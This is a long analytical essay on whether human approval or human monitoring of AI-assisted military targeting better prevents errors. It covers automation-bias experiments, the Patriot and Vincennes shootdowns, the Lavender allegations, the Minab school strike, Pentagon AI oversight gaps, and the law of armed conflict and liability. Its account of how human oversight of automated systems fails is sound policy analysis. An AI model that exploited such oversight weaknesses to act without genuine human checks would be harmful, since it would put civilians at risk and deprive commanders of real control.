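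After five practice rounds with feedback, participants tried to identify ten more aircraft. They had either ten or seven seconds for each, and the aircraft's features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

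Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they got advice. There were only two possible answers, so an aid that is right half the time will agree with a person's first answer about half the time. If almost nobody switched after the aid agreed with them, people switched to the aid's answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

Among people who got advice from an algorithm, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Moderate familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, which is a concern for a military that is introducing these tools to large numbers of people at once. Switching rose by three or four percentage points in the harder rounds, and by less than two when the source was described as extensively tested.

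The experiment has an important limitation as evidence about errors, because Horowitz and Kahn's count of switched answers includes changes from wrong to right. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, so deferring to almost any competent adviser would have been sensible. And they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a monitor or an approver usually sees the machine's answer first, which may make it harder to form an independent view.

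People sometimes trust machines too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) had people check facts online with the help of AI predictions. On the whole, participants gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also put in less effort when the AI's predictions had high confidence ratings. An officer could therefore ignore good advice on a doubtful target but approve a bad strike that the software rated as near certain. In targeting, errors rated with high confidence are more dangerous because people are less likely to examine them closely.

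### Long watches and sudden takeovers

Monitoring is also hard because someone watching a good system may go for days without seeing it make a mistake, a condition that a ten-round experiment can't reproduce.

After radar operators in the Second World War missed signals late in their watches, Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the British military. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had young servicemen watch a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in regular steps. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. In two-hour sessions, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter in each later half hour.

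Mackworth's signals came every two or three minutes on average. In the earlier example, software made 60 proposals an hour and 5% were wrong, so a monitor would have faced an error every 20 minutes. Better software would make errors rarer, which is mostly good, but people would have less reason to expect the errors that remained.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while also checking an automated system that monitored the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they missed most of its failures. They did much better when its reliability kept changing, and they missed very few failures when monitoring the engines was their only job. The last result matters most for targeting because an officer who monitors a battery will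 almost always have other work to do.

A monitor who notices a failure must still work out what is going on. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* by asking people to make navigation decisions with a computer's help and then making the computer fail. In some conditions the computer needed a person's consent, in others the person could only veto its choice, and in others it acted alone. After the failure, people who had understood less of the situation took longer to decide. The loss of understanding was worst with full automation, and Endsley and Kiris attributed it to people passively receiving the answer instead of actively working on the problem.

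This gives some reason to expect an approver to be more alert than a monitor, but it only weakly supports any particular difference between them, because an approver who clicks "yes" sixty times an hour may be just as passive.

Experiments with cars give a rough idea of how long people need to take over from a machine. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, though they knew how to drive, could see the road and only had to grasp the wheel. A monitor who has to find out whether a vehicle is a launcher would surely need longer, and when a veto window is short, the slowest officer's time matters more than the average.

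### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq illustrate these weaknesses in combat. Early on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery detected a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew believed they were its target.

Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio query. The Tornado didn't answer, and a British military inquiry later concluded that its equipment had probably failed. The battery's crew also lacked the communications that would have shown them the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

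The British investigators thought that waiting might have prevented the deaths, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also criticized the crew's training, which focused on general threats and taught too little about recognizing false alarms.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), officers ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

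The Tornado shootdown was closer to hurried approval, though people often cite both it and the F/A-18 shootdown as failures of human monitoring. The Tornado case involved a crew that launched the missile after accepting the software's output. The F/A-18 case shows the danger of monitoring more clearly, because an order that sounded like a precaution removed the last obstacle to a launch, and nobody had to decide that the target was real.

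Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They also blame the units' established practice of favoring the automated settings. If so, more careful operators would have helped only a little, because soldiers trained to trust the system would still tend to trust it when it was wrong.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

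On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian military aircraft also used that airport. The crew of the *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air defense system, shot down the airliner about seven minutes after takeoff.

Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. One reported that it was transmitting a military identification code. The airliner didn't reply to the ship's radio warnings. As it came closer, crew members reported that it was descending and picking up speed, as an attacking aircraft might. Captain Will Rogers authorized the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

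Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty then compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had been climbing the whole time and transmitting a civilian code. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to misread what it showed. One likely explanation for the military code is that an operator had left the ship's query pointed at the airport and picked up another aircraft there.

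Firing required a person's approval, and Rogers used nearly all the time he had before he gave the order. So the approval step worked as intended, but the commander's own crew gave him false information. An automatic system working from the recorded data might have spared the airliner, or might have shot it down if its settings treated any unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile.

The two cases make it hard to blame either arrangement alone. The crew of the *Vincennes* overrode accurate data, while the Patriot crews accepted false data. All the crews expected an attack and had little time. Three shootdowns can't show which arrangement causes more deaths, because nobody has a comparable count of the times a person correctly held fire.

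### Approval in twenty seconds

A person may also approve a strike without checking it much. The best-known allegation of this concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that used AI to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Yuval Abraham reported the allegation in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army had checked a sample of Lavender's results by hand and found that about 90% were right. They said the army then let them adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying reasons. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

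If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can get through 180 in an hour. Checking for a man's voice would catch a woman wrongly identified as a militant, but not a male police officer or aid worker whose phone habits resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and Israel's own rules.

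Outsiders can't settle the dispute with the public evidence. The officers' accounts agree in important respects, but they are anonymous, and nobody has published the system's records. The denial cites a rule that analysts must verify each target, but that doesn't establish how long they spent on each one or whether anyone enforced the rule in the first weeks of the war.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Abraham's article is part of the hearing record, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and other organizations. Oliverio reported that one witness, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, argued that an approval button does not show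 that a human is in control.

The experiments and the *Vincennes* case suggest that the witness is right about the button, but her argument is not evidence that US approvals are nominal. Better evidence would be how long officers spend on each proposal, what they look at, and how many they reject. A low rejection rate wouldn't be enough by itself, because it could mean either that the software is good or that the officers aren't checking.

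### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media said at least 168 children were killed, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026).

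The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls and separate entrances divided it from the base years before the attack, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. US intelligence databases still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

An intelligence analyst recorded some of the changes as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation. The correction therefore never reached the people who chose the targets. Everybody who worked from the record started with the same mistake, as with the hypothetical milk tanker on a target list.

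According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some US Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also said the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for finalizing targets.

If these accounts are accurate, the staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. Palantir, Maven's maker, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both the officials and the company could be right, because software can work as promised and still contribute to a disaster if its users believe it does more.

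The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school, that AI first proposed it as a target, or that the staff would have caught the mistake without AI. The site's false classification was years old, and an officer with a paper list could have repeated it.

The public evidence for over-reliance on AI also comes from anonymous officials who described an unpublished investigation. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its report, and The Straits Times cited sources who said senior officials wanted to wait until after the November elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Senate and House versions of the annual defense bill both contain language meant to get the report disclosed, though the House version would send it only to a committee.

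Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones, Lyngaas reports. Nothing known about the Minab strike contradicts him, but human approval did not prevent the school from being hit. Monitoring would not have prevented it either, because a person monitoring with the same database would have seen a military target and had no reason to object.

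### Who is watching the software?

People can check a system by reviewing each strike. Engineers and commanders can also track its performance over months to measure what it tends to get wrong, which officers need to know before they can allow for it.

On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's practice. It surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300. Among other tasks, these projects identify targets automatically, process surveillance data and support tactical decisions. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI.

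Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, but a team that tests its software properly should find some. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, though some projects were at an early stage, and "don't know" doesn't mean that monitoring won't happen. Ten projects are also too few to represent the other 290 or so.

The principles come from a 2021 memorandum and, as the review's director, Alissa Czyz, pointed out, lack the force of a department instruction. The office that helps people apply them had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*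 (2026).

A council meant to let parts of the department share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that time. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

Cuts have also affected the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg listed those cuts among the causes of the Minab strike. The Pentagon's inspector general had already issued findings on the department's civilian-harm staff in May 2026, and Oliverio covered those findings alongside the September hearing. These specialists matter to oversight because they have a reason to doubt a target, while most of the staff are trying to finish the target list.

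### Do the proposed remedies work?

The most encouraging evidence is for training. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes a study that compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and background. The cadets were less than half as likely to accept a mistaken answer from a chatbot. They scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI, and more of them looked at the tool's indication of its confidence.

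The headline overstates what the comparison shows. The researchers didn't train one group of cadets and leave another untrained, so the difference could come partly from the kind of person West Point admits. The cadets also weren't choosing targets in a war. Horowitz, who worked on the study, told Defense One that it suggests training could be effective, but that the cadets' training probably isn't representative of the military as a whole.

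Even excellent training would leave many errors uncaught if people have too much to review. The officer in the earlier example faces 60 proposals an hour, three of them wrong. Suppose training halves the share of errors that the officer looks at but misses. If the officer rushes through all 60 proposals, wrong actions fall from 1.8 an hour to 0.9. If the officer instead monitors and carefully checks only 20, they fall from 2.2 to 2.1, because nobody looks at most of the errors.

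That makes a limit on workload at least as important as training. The experiments by Parasuraman and his colleagues support such a limit, since people caught far more failures when they had nothing else to watch. But a limit requires more staff or slows decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a less demanding rule, a minimum of five seconds for a human decision. Five seconds could help a crew that has been following a missile for a minute, but it would do almost nothing for an officer seeing a target for the first time. Even the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator sometimes needed 20 seconds or more to take the wheel. A short minimum could also do harm if staffs came to treat it as the normal time for a check.

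Better displays can remove some causes of error. The crew of the *Vincennes* had to compare successive numbers to see whether an aircraft was climbing, so Fogarty's investigators recommended that the Navy improve how Aegis presented altitude. An arrow on the screen would have been harder to misread under fire. The remedies Kahn and colleagues list also include design, as well as training and organizational processes.

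When shown how confident the software was, the cadets used that information, but participants in the fact-checking experiment worked less hard when the AI was confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement for their task was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. That makes sense for checking facts, where an occasional mistake is tolerable. In targeting, the same arrangement would have automated the Minab case if the software had treated the database as reliable.

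Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to Hindustan Times. Such a tool could have prevented the strike on the school if it had flagged the playground. But it could also strengthen the habit that officials blamed for the strike, because staff would have more reason to assume that an unflagged target is valid. The Pentagon could test whether the tool helps by giving staff old targets with known mistakes and comparing how many mistakes they catch with and without it.

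Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The idea is sound, but the test should be whether the second source is independent of the first one's mistakes, not whether it uses AI. A commander who checked the Minab school against the military's own database would have used a non-AI source and got the same wrong answer. A recent photograph or a public map might have been independent of that error.

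The bill's legal safeguard also blurs the difference between approval and monitoring. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons. The "or" appears to let a military choose oversight, which could mean that a person monitors the weapon and can veto its actions.

Audit logs can show why a strike went wrong, though only afterwards. Without the recordings from the *Vincennes*, investigators might have believed the crew's sincere reports that the airliner was diving. Records of AI's part in targeting seem to be much worse. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when asked about civilian deaths in Iraq in 2024 from strikes that reportedly involved AI, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether anyone had used AI. Answering that question would require a log of what the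 software proposed, what was on the officer's screen, and how many seconds passed before the officer answered or the veto window closed.

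## Does the law of armed conflict require a person to approve each attack?

The law could treat approval and monitoring differently, even though a hurried approver may catch few more errors than a monitor. No treaty states that a person must approve each attack. The law of armed conflict, which the Pentagon calls the law of war, places duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether those people can meet all their duties before they switch a weapon on.

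### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would offer a definite advantage at the time. A missile launcher normally qualifies because of what it is, but a milk tanker qualifies only if the enemy puts it to military use, such as carrying fuel for launchers. The tanker can become a civilian object again when that use ends. People's status can change even faster. A soldier who surrenders or falls unconscious is no longer a lawful target.

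Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law provides no formula for this comparison. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available beforehand, so the number of civilians actually killed doesn't by itself determine whether the attack was lawful.

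The duty of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. This includes choosing a suitable weapon, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and canceling or suspending an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable under the circumstances, including military ones.

### Which of these rules bind the United States?

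Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed version of these rules. The United States signed it but never ratified it. The 1949 Geneva Conventions and the 1907 Hague rules on land warfare do bind the United States, but neither sets out in detail proportionality in attack or the duty to cancel an attack.

For those rules, the United States relies mainly on customary international law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions as binding. According to *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021), the Defense Department's Law of War Manual states that the United States supports many of the protocol's provisions because they match long-standing US practice or rest on customary principles.

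The United States has disputed some details, including what to do in cases of doubt. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if the person's status is in doubt. In the 2016 edition of the Manual, as quoted by Lawfare, the Pentagon denied that customary law contained this presumption. It changed its position in 2023, and the Manual now directs commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

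That change matters for human monitoring, because a monitored weapon fires when the officer is still in doubt. Under the 2023 text, an officer who can't tell a launcher from a tanker should veto the strike. But a defender of monitoring could reply that the software's match is information indicating a military objective, and the Manual doesn't specify how reliable a match has to be.

An enemy's conduct doesn't release US forces from these duties. LSU Law's *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, which reproduces an Army and Marine Corps handbook, states that Pentagon policy is to comply with the law of armed conflict even when the enemy violates it. An enemy's use of weapons that fire at anything that moves may affect which precautions are feasible, but it doesn't permit the United States to do the same.

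### The case that activation is enough

The Law of War Manual interprets the rules on attacks as imposing obligations on people, not on weapons. A missile, for example, has no legal duty to distinguish a launcher from a tanker. The person who fires it must have good reason to think that the attack will be lawful, but the law doesn't specify what action that person must take or when.

On this view, a commander can comply with the law by studying a valley, confirming that civilians have left, choosing a drone that has passed its tests, and limiting its targets, search area and flying time. The Pentagon's human-judgment standard follows the same reasoning.

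Several legal scholars reach similar conclusions. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argued that states had not accepted a legal requirement for a human to select and engage targets. Cherry (2021) considered existing law sufficient if states add responsible policies of their own. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argued that although distinction limits when and where forces may use autonomous weapons, it does not support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

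State practice supports the view that the law does not require a person to approve each attack. For decades, navies have used guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and states haven't generally treated each unapproved burst as a violation. If the law required approval of every engagement, using those guns in automatic mode would be unlawful.

The duty of precautions can favor autonomy. In a 2018 paper, which Danzin covers in *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the US government argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and less risky for civilians. If that were true of a particular weapon, a commander might have a legal reason to choose it.

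These arguments make it very hard to maintain that the law requires a person to approve each attack, but they don't establish that a decision at activation is always enough. The commander's reasons for activating the weapon have to remain valid until the last shot, and we can infer little about a drone that searches a road for hours from the case of a defensive gun aimed over open water.

### When monitoring could break the law

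Proportionality depends on facts that can change during an attack. The number of civilians near a launcher may double in a minute, and the advantage of destroying it falls sharply if its crew has run out of missiles. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the British air marshal Brian Burridge as saying that a person "at the end of the delivery chain" is expected under the law to make the final judgment about proportionality. Burridge was one senior officer commenting on drones, so his remark is evidence of how some militaries understood the rule but does not prove that states adopted that understanding as law.

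The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and assists people affected by war, has developed the argument most fully. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC starts from the same premise as the Pentagon, that people must comply with the law and can't delegate the task to a machine, but draws a stricter conclusion. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where, so that person must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful.

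A commander could make the necessary legal judgments in advance, without approving each attack, for a weapon that attacks warships in an empty stretch of sea for an hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks this is difficult, if not impossible, for weapons that attack people, because a target profile can't reliably capture signs of surrender or injury. It has similar doubts about weapons that attack civilian objects in temporary military use, such as a requisitioned truck. A missile launcher is easier to judge in advance, but cars next to it are still difficult to assess.

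The duty to cancel or suspend an attack creates a separate problem. The ICRC argues that instructions given before an attack can't be sufficient precautions by themselves, because attackers are legally expected to keep responding to new information. Suppose the software gives an officer 20 seconds' notice of a strike and a proper check takes three minutes. The officer can technically veto the strike, but will rarely find out in time that a target is civilian.

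A military lawyer could answer that the duty covers only feasible precautions, and that nobody can do a three-minute check in 20 seconds. That argument is persuasive for a ship under missile attack, but much weaker if the military chose the short window itself. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon can't justify skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a commander has time to wait for approval before a rocket battery fires, and waiting would reduce the danger to civilians, the law may require the commander to use a battery that waits for approval or to set the battery to wait.

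This is the closest that existing law comes to requiring human approval, and it depends on the circumstances. There is time for approval when a launcher stays within reach for six minutes, but not when a missile is ten seconds from a ship. But time alone may not be enough. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines a commander who has 90 seconds to authorize a strike and a legal officer who has 30 of them to give advice. The commander approves the strike, but it is doubtful how much legal judgment goes into the approval.

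The ICRC doesn't claim that a person must approve every engagement. It wants supervision, a timely way to intervene, and tight limits on targets, place and duration, and it wants states to write those limits into a new treaty. It acknowledges that states disagree about which limits existing law already imposes. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, the ICRC cited a UN expert group's conclusion that control over autonomous weapons is needed to comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. That conclusion doesn't specify how much control is needed, and Miller notes that a US delegate, Karl Chang, doubted in 2019 whether anyone could determine the level the law requires.

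### How long is one attack?

Both sides can agree that a person must judge "the attack" and still disagree about what that includes. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against an enemy, whether in offense or defense. The Protocol doesn't specify whether a drone that fires four missiles in six hours has made one attack or four, or whether an attack begins when the drone takes off or when it picks a target.

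| View of the attack | When a person must judge it | What follows for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Each shot is an attack that begins when the weapon picks a target | Shortly before each shot | Monitoring is risky unless the officer can really check each target |
| The whole operation is one attack | Before activation, and again if the facts change | One decision can cover many shots |
| Each engagement is an attack, but all of them begin at activation (the ICRC's view) | Before activation, for every strike that might follow | Lawful only with limits tight enough to foresee the possible strikes |

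Whether a commander is "in the loop" also depends on what counts as one attack. A commander who sends out a drone for six hours has approved the attack if the whole flight is one attack. If each shot is a separate attack, the commander has approved none of them individually. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the term "in the loop", partly because people can draw the boundaries of a process so differently.

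The ICRC can cite a 1996 protocol on mines that binds the United States. The protocol applies several rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when somebody sets it off. By analogy, this supports treating an attack as beginning when someone activates the weapon, though states wrote those rules for mines and might not extend them to drones.

The size of an attack also affects proportionality. The United States and ten other states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that military advantage should be assessed for the attack as a whole. Suppose a drone destroys three launchers on an empty road and a fourth beside a full bus. The deaths on the bus may look less excessive when weighed against the value of four launchers than of one.

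The ICRC accepts this method for strikes that serve a single plan, such as a coordinated raid on the radars of one air defense network, but not for unrelated strikes during the same flight. It also insists that an attack have defined limits. Without that restriction, a military could make almost any single strike look proportionate by lengthening the mission.

If a long operation counts as one attack, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack lasts as long as the operation does. A commander who relies on one decision at dawn for a six-hour operation must therefore keep checking whether that decision still holds.

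### Six hours over a road

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to patrol 20 kilometers of road from 6 a.m. until noon. The drone is allowed to attack only one model of missile launcher, and a monitoring officer has 40 seconds to veto each shot. Civilians left the area two weeks earlier. For the first three hours the drone sees only army trucks, which it ignores. At 9:10, cars, buses and milk tankers begin to fill the road.

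If the commander knew that a bridge would reopen at nine and that families were waiting to cross it, he or she could have foreseen the traffic and should have ended the mission before nine or arranged for a person to approve any later strike. If the civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger the drone's weapons, the ICRC would go further and call the activation itself an indiscriminate attack, even if the first three hours passed without harm.

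If nothing suggested that civilians would return, the decision at 6 a.m. was probably lawful. But by 9:10 the facts it relied on are no longer true. An officer who sees the cars has to act, and 40 seconds is too little time to check targets one by one in heavy traffic. The sensible precaution is to suspend the mission, or to make the drone wait for approval if it can.

Suppose that at 9:20 the drone finds a real launcher between two buses. The launcher is still a military objective, so distinction alone doesn't determine whether the strike is lawful. Someone must also weigh the launcher's destruction against the passengers' lives. The commander might have tried to make that judgment in advance by forbidding any shot at a target with another vehicle within 150 meters. That rule is a human decision, and it would save the passengers here if the sensors worked. But it can't adjust to the launcher's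 military value, which might be very high if the launcher is about to fire at a crowded base and very low if it has broken down. Forbidding the shot in every such case avoids this problem but gives up some lawful strikes.

The case is hardest when nobody notices the traffic because the officer is watching four other drones. Read literally, the duty to cancel applies only when a problem "becomes apparent", and nothing became apparent to this officer. But attackers must also do what is feasible to verify targets, and the ICRC says they must keep gathering information during the attack where they can. If the force could have assigned a second officer or ended the mission earlier, its failure to notice is a poor excuse. No court has settled how many drones one person may lawfully monitor.

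### Who answers if the drone hits a bus?

Suppose at 9:25 the drone misidentifies a bus as a launcher. The busy officer doesn't respond within 40 seconds, and the missile kills 14 passengers. Investigators could consider several kinds of responsibility, each requiring proof of something different.

| Who | Route | State of mind required | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring officer | Dereliction of duty under US military law | Neglect is enough if the officer knew or should have known of the duty | Nobody clearly assigned a duty to check each target, or 40 seconds gave no fair chance |
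| Officer or commander | War crime of attacking civilians | Intent, or on a broader view recklessness | They believed the target was a launcher |
| Commander | War crime of launching a disproportionate attack | Under the International Criminal Court's statute, knowledge that the harm would be clearly excessive | At 6 a.m. the commander expected no civilians |
| Commander | Command responsibility for subordinates' crimes | Knew, or had reason to know, of the crimes and failed to act | No subordinate committed a crime |
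| Developer | Aiding a war crime | Knowledge of the crime, or under the court's statute a purpose of facilitating it | The developer meant the software to find launchers |
| State | Responsibility for its forces' violations | No separate guilty mind | Victims may have no court that can hear the claim |

An officer who approves an attack by clicking "yes" has done something a prosecutor can examine, but an officer who monitors and stays silent may have agreed, not yet decided or been looking at another screen. Criminal liability for failing to act generally requires a duty to act and a real ability to do so, and having only a short time to veto an attack reduces that ability.

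The legal debate over the Minab school strike shows how important the mental element is, although no public information establishes that software initiated that attack. Rona (2026) points out in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Marta Bo treats the criminality of targeting errors as central to debates about the law.

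Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that recklessness may be enough to make an attack on civilians "wilful". A reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it without justification. Some international judgments support that reading, but the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and the United States isn't a member of the court. In the drone case, a commander who had read a warning about the bridge and ignored it might be reckless, while one who never opened it might be only negligent.

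Negligence can still lead to a military trial. Orenstein, who analyzed the Minab strike for Just Security, considers Article 92 of the US military's criminal code a more realistic basis for charges than the law of war crimes. In a passage that appears in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), Orenstein explains that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove an intent to hit a school, only that someone culpably neglected a legal duty. Article 92 would also suit the drone case better than war crimes law, if the military had written down what a monitor must do. However, a conviction would carry lighter penalties than one for a war crime, and the same military that set up the mission would decide whether to prosecute.

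Command responsibility covers a commander's failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Software isn't a subordinate that can commit a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply if the monitoring officer committed no crime either. Prosecutors would then have to focus on the commander's own decisions to activate the drone, leave it running and give one officer five drones to watch.

Holding the developer liable is even harder. A company that hid its software's known tendency to confuse buses with launchers would be in a worse legal position than one whose software made an unexpected mistake, but in either case it would be difficult to prove that the company knowingly assisted a war crime. Civil suits face other obstacles. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, victims' relatives sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In 1992 a federal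 appeals court rejected the claims, holding that the law did not allow such suits over wartime combat.

State responsibility avoids most of these questions about individuals' states of mind. A 1907 Hague convention that binds the United States makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the state may owe compensation for violations. The claimant still has to show that the strike broke the law, and lawyers disagree about whether a strike based on an honest and reasonable mistake does so. The United States settled Iran's case over Flight 655 in 1996, agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without admitting liability.

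An article summarized on Just Security's *Armed Conflict* page argues that pursuing individuals shouldn't obscure the state's responsibility for the strike on the school. This argument is stronger for monitored weapons, because the decisions that make a veto ineffective, such as how long an operator has to use it and how many screens the operator must watch, may come from many offices that intended no harm. A state can be responsible for the combined result even if no individual committed a crime.

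### Legal review when the software changes

Lawyers can stop some of these problems before a weapon enters service. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by that requirement, but Pentagon policy requires legal review of its weapons.

Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use. They can ask whether a drone recognizes launchers reliably enough to be aimed at a military objective, and whether an operator can stop it. Because they can't determine whether a particular bus will be on a particular road at 9:25, the commander still has the same duties after a favorable review.

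Software makes the review harder because a weapon may change after it is approved. Suppose the enemy starts covering launchers with canvas, and engineers retrain the drone to recognize the covered shape. In tests, the new version finds 90% of launchers instead of 70%, but it also mistakes 3% of civilian trucks for launchers instead of 1%. If 1,000 civilian trucks pass, it would mistake 30 of them for launchers instead of 10. An engineer could reasonably report the update as an improvement, but a lawyer would want to know how many trucks use the road before judging it.

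The ICRC says states must conduct a new review when a change affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, as this update clearly does. The Pentagon's directive requires another senior review only when changes are substantial, and lets officials decide which changes qualify. Frequent updates would make either rule hard to follow. Reviewers could approve a range of performance in advance and require a new review only if test results fall outside it, but that works only if test conditions resemble those on the roads where the drone will fly.

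Software that keeps learning after activation poses a more basic problem, because no lawyer may have reviewed the version that fires. The ICRC considers such a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if its users can't foresee how it will behave. Freezing the software before each mission would avoid this problem, but the drone would then adapt more slowly to new enemy disguises.

Software that only recommends targets may escape weapons review because it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense. The essay on The Cove calls for a new legal review when a military updates, retrains or replaces the model behind such a system. It cites the Pentagon's break with Anthropic as an example of how abruptly a supplier can change. A model could be replaced over a weekend, and the targeting staff would see the same screen and approval button even though the new model makes different mistakes.

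## Is it wrong to let a machine begin a lethal action?

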